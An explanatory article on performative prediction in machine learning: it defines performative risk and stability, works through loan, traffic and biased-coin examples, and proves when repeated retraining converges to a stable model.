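# Performative risk and performative stability: two ways to judge a model that changes its own data

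## What changes when a model affects the data it is judged on?

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. A bank's estimate of a borrower's risk affects the interest rate, which affects whether the borrower repays. A traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", carries out an act instead of describing one. Economists and philosophers have argued about such predictions since the 1920s. The subject entered machine learning with *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), whose first version appeared in 2020.

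### Learning from a fixed source of data

A predictive model is a rule that takes a description x of a case, called its features, and returns a prediction of an outcome y. The rule contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and θ denotes the list of them. In a credit model, x might hold an applicant's income and record of late payments, θ might hold the weight on each, and y would be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for model θ on one data point z = (x, y). Under squared loss, the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so a forecast of a 20% chance of default gets a penalty of 0.64 if the borrower defaults and 0.04 if the borrower repays.

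One borrower is weak evidence about a model, so supervised learning (learning from past cases with known outcomes) uses averages. The standard assumption is that cases are drawn independently from a single probability distribution D over features and outcomes, and the goal is to find the θ with the lowest expected loss, E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D. For borrowers who default one time in five, the 20% forecast has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and no other single number does better. Nobody observes D directly, but a model's average loss on a large enough fresh sample is close to its expected loss on D, so low loss on past cases is evidence of low loss on new ones.

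All of this assumes that D stays fixed. In the expression for expected loss, θ appears only in the penalty, so switching models changes the penalties but not the cases. The assumption is harmless for a model that classifies photographs of galaxies, because labeling a galaxy doesn't change its shape. The standard theory makes the same assumption about people, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey, *Performative Prediction*.

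Suppose the 20% figure came from years in which every borrower paid the same interest rate, and the bank now charges more to anyone the model marks as risky. If the higher interest rate raises the default rate to 30%, the same forecast has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22. The forecast was right for the data the model learned from, but it became wrong once the bank used it to set interest rates.

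### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single distribution D with a function called the distribution map. For each model θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the ordinary theory applies. Otherwise, θ determines both the penalties and which cases occur.

"Performative Prediction" opens with the example of a credit score. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a borrower on the ordinary interest rate has a 20% chance of default, and each ten points of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add five points of actual risk. A forecast of 20% then produces a default rate of 30%, and correcting the forecast to 30% raises the default rate to 35%. The two agree only at 40%. The prediction is self-fulfilling in the loose sense that predicting more risk creates more risk,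 although most forecasts are still wrong.

Traffic forecasts work in the opposite direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation service finds that a small country road is faster, many drivers take the advice, and the country road jams. Suppose that a forecast of an empty road fills it to 90% of capacity, a forecast of a full road leaves it at 10%, and the response is linear in between. Forecasts below 50% are then too low, forecasts above 50% are too high, and a forecast of exactly 50% is correct.

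In both cases the model alters outcomes. Applicants can also alter their features, which may be harder for the bank to handle. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could perhaps fix the interest-rate problem by predicting default at each rate, but they see no such easy fix once customers change their payment patterns to get a better prediction. Suppose 100 applicants have a low-debt profile and 5 of them will default, while 10 of 50 other applicants will. If the 50 rearrange their accounts to look like the 100, the low-debt profile covers 150 people and 15 defaults. Its default rate doubles from 5% to 10%, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. The literature on strategic classification studies such responses, usually by assuming a particular cost function for changing each feature. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework,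 which replaces the cost function with a limit on how far the distribution can move when the model changes.

The map can therefore change the features, the outcomes or both. An applicant who pays off a debt to earn a better score changes both, since the new profile is accurate and the risk of default is lower. In other settings only the outcomes can change. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of heart disease made from a patient's age and smoking history. The forecast may change the treatment, and through it the disease, but it can't change the history. The influence can also be intended and useful. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and if the help works, those predictions will be wrong.

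Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) as the result of an intervention: the data that would arise if someone set the model's parameters to θ. These can differ from the data observed when θ happens to be in use. If a bank uses its strict model only during recessions, its records will show strict scoring alongside many defaults. Much of that association will be due to the recessions, and D(θ) excludes that part.

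The basic theory also assumes that the map from models to distributions is stateless, meaning that deploying the same model at two different times induces the same distribution, whatever the deployer used in between. A bank that goes back to last year's model gets last year's distribution back, even if its applicants have spent the intervening months learning how to game a different model. This is plainly too simple a description of people, since it excludes slow responses as well as drift from outside causes. But it makes the question well-posed, because each model can be judged on a single distribution. Earlier work on drifting data allowed the distribution to change for any reason, and Perdomo and colleagues note that researchers working at that level of generality had trouble even agreeing on an objective.

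The deployer usually doesn't know the map from θ to D(θ). It sees data from D(θ) only for the models it has deployed. It can score any other model on those data, but it can't see how deploying that model would have changed them.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The worry that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his habilitation thesis that economic forecasting was impossible using only economic theory and statistics. Many of his contemporaries wanted to apply new statistical methods to the business cycle. Morgenstern objected, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that affected the forecasted outcome. He thought this problem was peculiar to social events, and one of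 his examples was Sherlock Holmes trying to escape Moriarty. Holmes plans to take the train to Dover. Moriarty will expect that and wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can expect that too, and the reasoning never ends.

Two papers offered a reply in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to the published price forecast. The economist Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are unpublished and have no effect, from public predictions, which can change events. They then asked when a public prediction could still be correct.

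Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if p = R(p), that is, if the gap g(p) = R(p) − p is zero.

- At p = 0 the gap equals R(0), which is zero or more, because no outcome lies below 0.
- At p = 1 the gap equals R(1) − 1, which is zero or less, because no outcome lies above 1.
- If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then g is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero somewhere between 0 and 1.

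At that point the forecast and its outcome agree. The graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

So Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. A forecast can influence its target and still be right if the forecaster allows for the influence, as with the 50% forecast for the country road. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties in social prediction were those of private prediction, which a forecaster would face even if nobody heard the forecast. Grunberg still held this view three decades later, when he wrote in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction at least one correct prediction exists.

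If R has jumps, there may be no forecast that matches the probability it produces. Suppose a health ministry vaccinates only when the published probability of an outbreak is at least 50%, and that an outbreak is certain without vaccination and impossible with it. Any forecast below 50% then guarantees an outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or more prevents one, so every possible forecast is wrong. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by randomising. If the ministry's forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between publishing 49.9% and 50%, outbreaks occur half the time and the average forecast is almost exactly right, though each individual forecast is still badly off. Perdomo's general result doesn't require R to be continuous, only that outcomes lie within a bounded range.

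Philosophers also criticized Simon's use of the theorem. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in *Inquiry*, argued that the proof rested mainly on assumptions about how people react rather than on mathematics. Simon replied in the same issue. The criticism is fair up to a point, because no theorem can establish that the public's reaction is a continuous function of the forecast, or a definite function of anything. A narrower objection is that votes come in whole numbers and so can't vary continuously. This is less serious, because if the true vote share always stays within one voter of some continuous curve, a forecast exists that is right to within one voter.

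*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies public predictions in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. It shows that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, which means knowing every equation of the market and how far suppliers will believe the announcement. If drivers respond only half as strongly to the country-road forecast, the correct forecast moves from 50% to about 64%, so a forecaster who misjudges the public's trust will publish the wrong number. Palacio-Vera's own model requires less knowledge. In it, people revise their expectations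 after each error. If enough of them tend to do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers avoiding a jam do, the forecaster can make a correct public forecast without knowing how far the public will believe it, provided a correct private forecast is also possible.

The 1954 result does not show whether the correct forecast is a good one to publish. In the extreme case R(p) = p, every forecast comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

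### From one forecast to a model of many people

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon dealt with one central forecast of one aggregate outcome. Perdomo and colleagues studied the same problem for models that use each person's features to make a separate prediction for that person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the individual predictions then cause the shift in the population. Each loan applicant responds to a score, or to an offer based on it, and those responses add up to the shift. The features can change as well, whereas in the earlier work only the outcome could.

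The newer theory also drops the assumption that a correct private prediction is available. A bank picks its model from a limited class, such as models that add up weighted features, and perhaps no model in the class would match the default rates of every kind of applicant even if applicants never reacted. The theory therefore compares models by their loss, in two ways, instead of requiring the forecast to equal the outcome. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of all available models on the data it induces. It has low performative risk if its expected loss on those data is low compared with the expected loss other models would have on the data they induce.

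In the example of the invented borrowers, the stable forecast does not have the lowest performative risk. A forecast of 40% is stable because 40% of borrowers then default, and no other forecast would do better on those borrowers. Its expected loss is 0.24. A forecast of zero is wrong, since a fifth of borrowers default even at the ordinary rate, but its expected loss is only 0.20 because the cheaper loan leads to fewer defaults.

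## What are performative risk and performative stability, and why do they differ?

When a bank compares the model it uses with one it might use instead, the two models play different parts. Borrowers respond to the model in use, and the bank scores the alternative on the data that result. Perdomo and colleagues kept these parts separate with a function called the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

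The first argument is the deployed model, which determines the data. The second is the model under evaluation, which determines the penalties. If both are the same model, the result is its performative risk, the loss that the deployer actually incurs once people have responded:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

With these functions, the two comparisons from the last section become exact.

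- θ_PO is performatively optimal if PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ) for every available model θ.
- θ_PS is performatively stable if DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ′) for every available model θ′.

So if a bank deploys θ_PS and collects new data, it will find no model that does better on those data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an approximate version, in which a model is τ-stable if no other model beats it by more than τ on the data that its own deployment induces.

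### Rows and the diagonal

We can picture DPR as a table with a row for each model the bank might deploy and a column for each model it might evaluate. For the invented borrowers of the last section, deploying a forecast p produces a default rate of q = 0.2 + 0.5p. Evaluating a forecast p′ on those borrowers gives an expected loss of q(1 − p′)² + (1 − q)p′². The full table has a row and a column for every forecast from 0% to 100%. A few of its entries are below, with performative risk in bold.

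| Deployed forecast (resulting default rate) | Loss of 0% | Loss of 20% | Loss of 30% | Loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (20%) | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 20% (30%) | 0.30 | **0.22** | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% (40%) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 | **0.24** |

The bold entries lie on the table's diagonal, where the deployed and evaluated forecasts are the same. A forecast is stable if its bold entry is the lowest in its row, which is true only of the 40% forecast. It is optimal if its bold entry is the lowest on the diagonal. Performative risk here is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the optimal forecast is 0%.

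PR(θ_PO) can never exceed PR(θ_PS), because both are on the diagonal and PR(θ_PO) is the lowest number there. Neither property implies the other. The 40% forecast is stable but not optimal. The optimal forecast, 0%, is not stable because a forecast of 20% would have a lower loss, 0.16, on the same borrowers.

A stable model may not exist. In the last section's health ministry example, the best forecast is 100% in every row below 50% and 0% in every other row, so no forecast is the best in its own row. There is still an optimal forecast, 50%, which has a performative risk of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues used an example with this structure to show that stability needs some limit on how abruptly the data can change.

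Verifying the two properties also takes different data. Deploying a model gives the bank data for one row. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this is enough to test for stability, because the bank can fit the best model to the new data and check whether the deployed model does as well. Optimality also depends on the other diagonal entries, each in a different row. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to an opinion in an echo chamber. Everything the bank observes confirms the model, but only because the model influenced what the bank observes.

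The entries off the diagonal can arise in practice, since a bank could publish one model and privately use another. In the table, it could tell borrowers that their risk is 0% and make its own decisions on a forecast of 20%, for a loss of 0.16. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) study this kind of deception in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. They prove that, for losses that curve upward in the parameters, an institution can always gain from it when the optimal model is not stable. In that case the optimal model is not the best in its own row of the table, so the institution can publish it and privately use a model from the same row with a lower loss.

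### Leaders and followers

Both properties have counterparts in game theory, with the bank as one player and its borrowers as the other. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and the followers respond to it. If the bank were the leader and knew how borrowers would respond to each model, it would compare the diagonal entries and deploy the optimal model.

Perdomo and colleagues made this identification for strategic classification, where applicants adjust their features to suit the bank's model. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, note that it extends to any distribution map if we think of D(θ) as the population's best response under some unspecified preferences. The mathematics doesn't depend on this interpretation, so it also applies to drivers who jam a country road without having jointly chosen to.

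In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best reply to the other's. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a stable model fits this description because it is the bank's best choice for the current data, which are the population's response to that model. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a decision-maker facing uncertain conditions that depend on another agent's response. At a stable model, the bank takes borrowers' behavior as given, whereas a bank choosing the optimal model acts as a Stackelberg leader and expects that behavior to change.

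Papers differ, however, in what they call a Nash equilibrium. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term for the optimal model. This is defensible if the borrowers' strategy is a rule for responding to every model the bank might choose, because the bank must then expect the data to change if it switches models. If their strategy is just their current behavior, the optimal model is not a Nash equilibrium, because a bank that has deployed the 0% forecast would rather have the 20% one. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) uses the term differently again, for several firms whose models affect one another's data. It distinguishes Nash equilibria, where each firm allows for its own effect on the data, from performatively stable equilibria, where none of them does.

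### The biased coin

In the example above, all borrowers received the same forecast, and the optimal forecast was at the edge of the possible range. Neither is true of the standard example in the field. Perdomo and colleagues describe it as a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues retell it as a story about loans, which is easier to follow.

Let X be +1 for an applicant with a good record and −1 for one with a bad record, and let Y be 1 if the applicant repays. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1.

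- The forecast chance of repayment is ½ + θX.
- The actual chance is P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + μX + εθX.
- The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

So θ is the distance of each forecast from 50%, and μ + εθ is the distance of the actual chance from 50%. If the bank forecast 50% for everybody, the actual distance would be μ, and the model's influence adds εθ to that. If ε is positive, the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because applicants with good forecasts get cheaper loans.

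To find the two solutions, it is useful to split the loss. If an outcome has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected squared loss is

q(1 − q) + (q − f)².

The term q(1 − q) is the outcome noise, the loss that remains even if the forecast is exactly right, because individual outcomes are still uncertain. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The term (q − f)² is the squared miscalibration, the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

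For the loan applicants, q is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. Since X² is always 1, the noise is ¼ − (μ + εθ)² for both groups, and it makes no difference how many applicants belong to each. The whole table is therefore

DPR(θ, θ′) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ′)².

Within a row, θ is fixed and only the squared miscalibration depends on θ′. The best model in the row is θ′ = μ + εθ, which has no miscalibration. A stable model must be the best in its own row, so it satisfies θ = μ + εθ. Solving for θ gives

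θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε), with PR(θ_PS) = ¼ − μ²/(1 − ε)².

Along the diagonal θ′ equals θ, and the noise varies as well. Expanding the squares gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. If ε is below ½, the curve bends upward and its minimum is where the slope is zero:

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), with PR(θ_PO) = ¼ − μ²/(1 − 2ε),

as long as this value of θ is no more than 1. Subtracting the two risks gives the cost of choosing the stable model:

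PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) = μ²ε² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²).

The extra performative risk is zero only if μ or ε is zero. For small ε it is roughly μ²ε², so halving ε, the model's influence on the data, cuts it to about a quarter.

The table below gives the results for μ = 0.2, first when forecasts are partly self-fulfilling and then when they are partly self-defeating. The forecasts and chances are for applicants with good records.

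| ε | Model | θ | Forecast | Actual chance | Noise | Squared miscalibration | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0 | 0.1789 |
| 0.25 | Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| −0.25 | Stable | 0.16 | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 | 0 | 0.2244 |
| −0.25 | Optimal | 0.133 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 0.2222 | 0.0011 | 0.2233 |

### Why the optimal model is wrong on purpose

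With ε = 0.25, the stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model forecasts a 90% chance of repayment for a good applicant, when the actual chance is 80%, and 10% for a bad applicant, when it is 20%. Yet the optimal model has the lower loss, because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups further apart and make repayment easier to predict. The loss from noise falls by 0.0189, while miscalibration adds only 0.01.

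Some exaggeration always helps here. As the bank increases θ from the stable model, the reduction in noise is proportional to the increase, while the penalty for miscalibration grows with its square. For a small increase, the reduction in noise therefore outweighs the penalty. The bank benefits from raising θ until any further increase would add more to the penalty than it saves by reducing noise.

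With ε = −0.25, confident forecasts instead pull both groups' repayment rates towards 50%, which makes repayment harder to predict. The optimal model's forecasts are therefore closer to 50% than the actual repayment rates. A bank that aims for low performative risk may thus make forecasts that are too confident or not confident enough, depending on how people respond.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same trade-off from the position of a bank that already has a model in use. Call that model φ. The performative risk of a new model θ is then

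PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

DPR(φ, θ) is the new model's current-conditions risk, its loss on the bank's current data. The bracket is the change in loss when the population moves to D(θ). A deployer can lower performative risk by fitting the current data better, which is ordinary learning, or by moving the data to a distribution with lower loss, which is steering.

Suppose ε is 0.25 and the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model's loss is 0.1967, worse than the stable model's 0.1789. Once applicants respond, its loss falls by 0.0267 to 0.17. A bank that tested the optimal model on its existing records would reject it, even though switching would lower the loss. The improvement comes entirely from steering applicants, and the lower loss doesn't settle whether a bank should be allowed to do that.

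The overall gain in this example is small, about 5% of the stable model's risk, but it can be much larger. In the extreme case where the chance of the outcome always equals the forecast p, every forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, and its performative risk is p(1 − p). Forecasting 50% for everyone gives a risk of 0.25, the highest possible, while forecasting 0% or 100% gives a risk of zero. Perdomo proved more generally that forecasts can match the probability of the outcome exactly, for every combination of features, yet explain none of the outcome's variation and have the highest performative risk of any available model. Calibration alone is therefore no evidence that performative risk is low.

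### The slope of performative risk has two terms

The split into noise and miscalibration belongs to squared loss, but the underlying reason for the difference is general. In PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), the model appears twice, so changing it has two effects. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write the gradient, which is the slope in each parameter, as a sum:

∇PR(θ) = ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) + ∇₁DPR(θ, θ).

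The fit term, ∇₂DPR, is the effect of changing the evaluated model while the data stay the same. It equals the average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ), which the bank can estimate from data it already has. The shift term, ∇₁DPR, is the effect of changing the data while the penalties stay the same. If D(θ) has a density p_θ that varies smoothly with θ, the shift term is

∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz.

This weights the loss at each data point by how quickly the point becomes more or less common as θ changes. To calculate it, the bank needs to know how the population responds.

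Suppose a stable model is in the interior of the set of available models, meaning that the bank could adjust its parameters slightly in any direction. Its fit term must then be zero, because otherwise some small adjustment would lower the loss on the same data. Stability places no condition on the shift term. At an interior optimum, the sum of the two terms must be zero, so both may be large as long as they cancel.

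In the coin example, the fit term is 2(θ − μ − εθ) and the shift term is −2εθ. With ε = 0.25, they are 0 and −0.133 at the stable model, so a larger θ would lower performative risk. At the optimal model, they are 0.2 and −0.2. Retraining responds only to the fit term, so if it converges, it reaches a stable model.

A pricing example shows how much the shift term can matter. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues adapt it from Izzo and colleagues. An airline sets a price, demand falls as the price rises, and the loss is negative revenue. With round numbers close to the averages in their simulation, average demand at a price of p is 18 − 1.5p. The best price is 6, at which the airline sells 9 tickets and earns 54. But this price isn't stable, because if demand were fixed at 9 tickets, a higher price would always earn more. The same holds at any price with positive demand, so the only stable price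 is 12, at which nobody buys a ticket. Few airlines would make this mistake, because they know that customers respond to prices, but the response to a predictive model may be much less obvious.

### When one model is both stable and optimal

In the simplest case, people don't respond to the model, so the distribution map is constant and all rows of the table are identical. The lowest entry in a row is then also the lowest on the diagonal, and both definitions reduce to the ordinary best model of supervised learning.

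A model can also be both stable and optimal when people do respond to it. If the shift term is zero at an interior stable model, the whole gradient of performative risk is zero there. If performative risk is also convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, the model is optimal, because a convex function is at its lowest wherever its slope is zero.

An example by Miller and colleagues shows why convexity is needed. It involves three quantities that are central to the theory.

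- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin example, the size of ε is exactly this sensitivity.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the loss gradient can change with the data: ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.
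- Strong convexity, γ, guarantees that the loss curves upward in the parameters at least as sharply as (γ/2)‖θ‖² does.

Their ratio ρ = εβ/γ, the feedback ratio, measures the model's influence on the data relative to the curvature of the loss.

Let θ be a number between −1 and 1, let every data point be z = εθ, and let the loss be −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Both terms of the gradient are zero at θ = 0, which is a stable model. Substituting εθ for z gives

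PR(θ) = γ(½ − ρ)θ².

If ρ is below ½, this curve bends upward and the stable model is optimal, but if ρ is above ½, the curve bends downward and the stable model is the worst one available. The loss is strongly convex in both cases, and retraining converges to θ = 0 as long as ρ is below 1. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, for example, the performative risk is −0.25θ². A bank that retrained its model would approach a risk of 0, when it could have had −0.25 by choosing either end of the range.

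Finally, a stable model is also optimal if its loss is the lowest anywhere in the table, because no diagonal entry can then be lower. This happens mainly when a model perfectly predicts a deterministic outcome. If a forecast that the country road will be 50% full always leaves it exactly 50% full, the squared loss is zero, and no other forecast can do better. Grunberg and Modigliani's correct price forecast also has zero squared loss when the market's response is certain, so under that loss they would not have had to choose between stability and optimality.

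Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say the two notions differ because machine learning doesn't assume perfect prediction. The coin example shows that "perfect" has to mean more than correct probabilities. In every row of its table, some available model gives exactly the right probability for each group, but stability and optimality still differ. For the two notions to coincide, the outcomes themselves must be certain, or at least the bank must have no way to make them more certain by changing its forecasts.

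These conditions are sufficient, but they are far from a full account of when a stable model is optimal. Farina and Perdomo's November 2026 version still lists finding natural conditions on the distribution map that guarantee this as an open problem. An answer would help in practice, because deployers have much better methods for finding stable models than optimal ones.

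## When does repeated retraining reach a stable model?

When a bank notices that its model has become less accurate, it usually fits a new one to recent data and deploys that instead. If borrowers react to the new model, the data change again and the bank has to repeat the process. Perdomo and colleagues describe each round with a function G, where G(θ) is the best fit to the data that θ induces:

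G(θ) = the model θ′ with the lowest DPR(θ, θ′).

In the table of the last section, G finds the lowest entry in row θ and returns its column. Retraining starts from some model θ₀ and sets θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) in every round. A model is stable if G leaves it unchanged. The bank can retrain this way without knowing the distribution map, because each round uses only data collected while the current model is in use.

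In the coin example, G(θ) = μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a bank that begins by forecasting 50% for everybody (θ = 0) goes through the models

0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, …

and approaches the stable model, 0.267. Its distance from that model falls to a quarter in each round.

Retraining can also converge when forecasts are self-defeating, though it overshoots each time. The country road fills to 90% after a forecast of 0%, to 18% after a forecast of 90%, and to about 76% after a forecast of 18%. The forecasts alternate between too low and too high, but each is a fifth closer to 50% than the one before. After ten rounds, the forecast is still about 5 points off.

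### Three conditions

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers both examples. It uses the three quantities from the last section. Sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, smoothness β limits how much the loss gradient changes when the data move, and strong convexity γ sets a minimum curvature for the loss.

Sensitivity uses the earth mover's distance, W₁, to measure how far the data distribution moves. If the default rate rises from 20% to 30%, a tenth of the probability moves from outcome 0 to outcome 1, so W₁ is 0.1. If every applicant lowers a debt measure by 0.3, W₁ is 0.3.

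The proof uses a fact about W₁ called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If a function of the data changes by at most L per unit change in the data, then its average changes by at most L times the W₁ distance between the old and new distributions.

The proof also uses strong convexity in a more exact form, which requires the loss to lie above each of its tangents by at least a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖².

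As a result, the gradient of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum can move far only if the gradient changes a lot.

These conditions suggest why the feedback ratio ρ = εβ/γ matters. If the bank changes its deployed model by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε, the gradient changes by at most εβ, and the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. Changing the units of the parameters doesn't change ρ. If the bank doubles all its parameter values by using smaller units, ε and β both halve, but γ falls to a quarter of its value.

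### The contraction theorem

**Theorem.** If the distribution map is ε-sensitive and the loss is β-smooth in the data and γ-strongly convex in the parameters, then

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖ for all models θ and φ.

If ρ is also below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it at the rate

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

To prove the first part, let a = G(θ) and b = G(φ). We then compare a lower and an upper bound on the same slope.

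*The lower bound.* On the data from θ, the best model is a. Moving from a towards b therefore can't lower the loss at first, so the slope in that direction is zero or more at a. Strong convexity makes it rise along the way, which gives, at b,

(b − a)·∇₂DPR(θ, b) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

*The upper bound.* On the data from φ, the best model is b, so moving from b towards a can't lower the loss either. This means that (b − a)·∇₂DPR(φ, b) ≤ 0. The quantity on the left is the average of (b − a)·∇ℓ(z; b) over the data from φ. By smoothness, that function changes by at most β‖b − a‖ per unit change in z. Its average over the data from θ can then exceed its average over the data from φ by at most β‖b − a‖ × W₁, and sensitivity limits W₁ to ε‖θ − φ‖. Hence

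(b − a)·∇₂DPR(θ, b) ≤ εβ‖b − a‖ ‖θ − φ‖.

Combining the bounds and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives ‖b − a‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖. (If a and b are equal, there is nothing to prove.)

The second part follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. When ρ is below 1, each change of model is at most ρ times the previous one, so the changes shrink at least geometrically and the models converge to a limit that G leaves unchanged. There can't be two such limits, because G would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Setting φ = θ_PS in the first part gives the convergence rate.

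Cutting the distance to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 66 if ρ is 0.9, and 688 if ρ is 0.99. For the coin, β and γ are equal, so ρ is the size of ε, which explains why the distance fell to exactly a quarter.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of Grunberg and Modigliani's result. The continuity argument showed only that a fixed point exists, whereas retraining also finds it.

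### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues gave a counterexample for each condition. In the first, the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the best fit becomes 1. Retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, unless it starts at the stable model, 0.

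This happens however small ε is. With ε = 0.001, the outcome never exceeds 0.001 in size, but a linear loss has no curvature to keep the best fit near the middle, so even a tiny slope puts the best fit at one end. Strong convexity mainly speeds up training in ordinary learning, but here it can determine whether retraining converges at all.

The bank can itself add curvature to the loss with a penalty of (α/2)θ². The best fit then becomes −(εβ/α)θ, as long as that value is in the allowed range. With β = 1, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.01, each round brings θ ten times closer to 0. Such penalties are common in machine learning, where they discourage extreme parameters, but they change the loss, so they can change which model is stable.

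The example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. Take ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40. Deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.2, and the best fit is −5, where the first term reaches its minimum of −40. Deploying −5 gives y = −0.5, and the best fit is 2 again. The gradient jumps at the kink, so a small change in the data can move the best fit far.

Retraining can fail to reach a stable model when ρ is 1 or more. For example, with squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, the best fit to the data produced by θ is 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, each round adds 1 to the parameter, and no model on the number line is stable. If ε is larger than 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it.

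These examples show that the theorem fails if any condition is dropped, but retraining may still converge on a particular problem that violates them. This matters for neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions. Squared loss has this property no matter how the network computes them. The paper's result also requires a different measure of sensitivity and further assumptions.

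### When a stable model exists at all

A stable model can exist under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to find it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that there is at least one if

- the set of available models is compact (closed and bounded) as well as convex,
- the loss is convex in the parameters and continuous in the data and parameters together, and
- the distribution map is ε-sensitive, for any finite ε.

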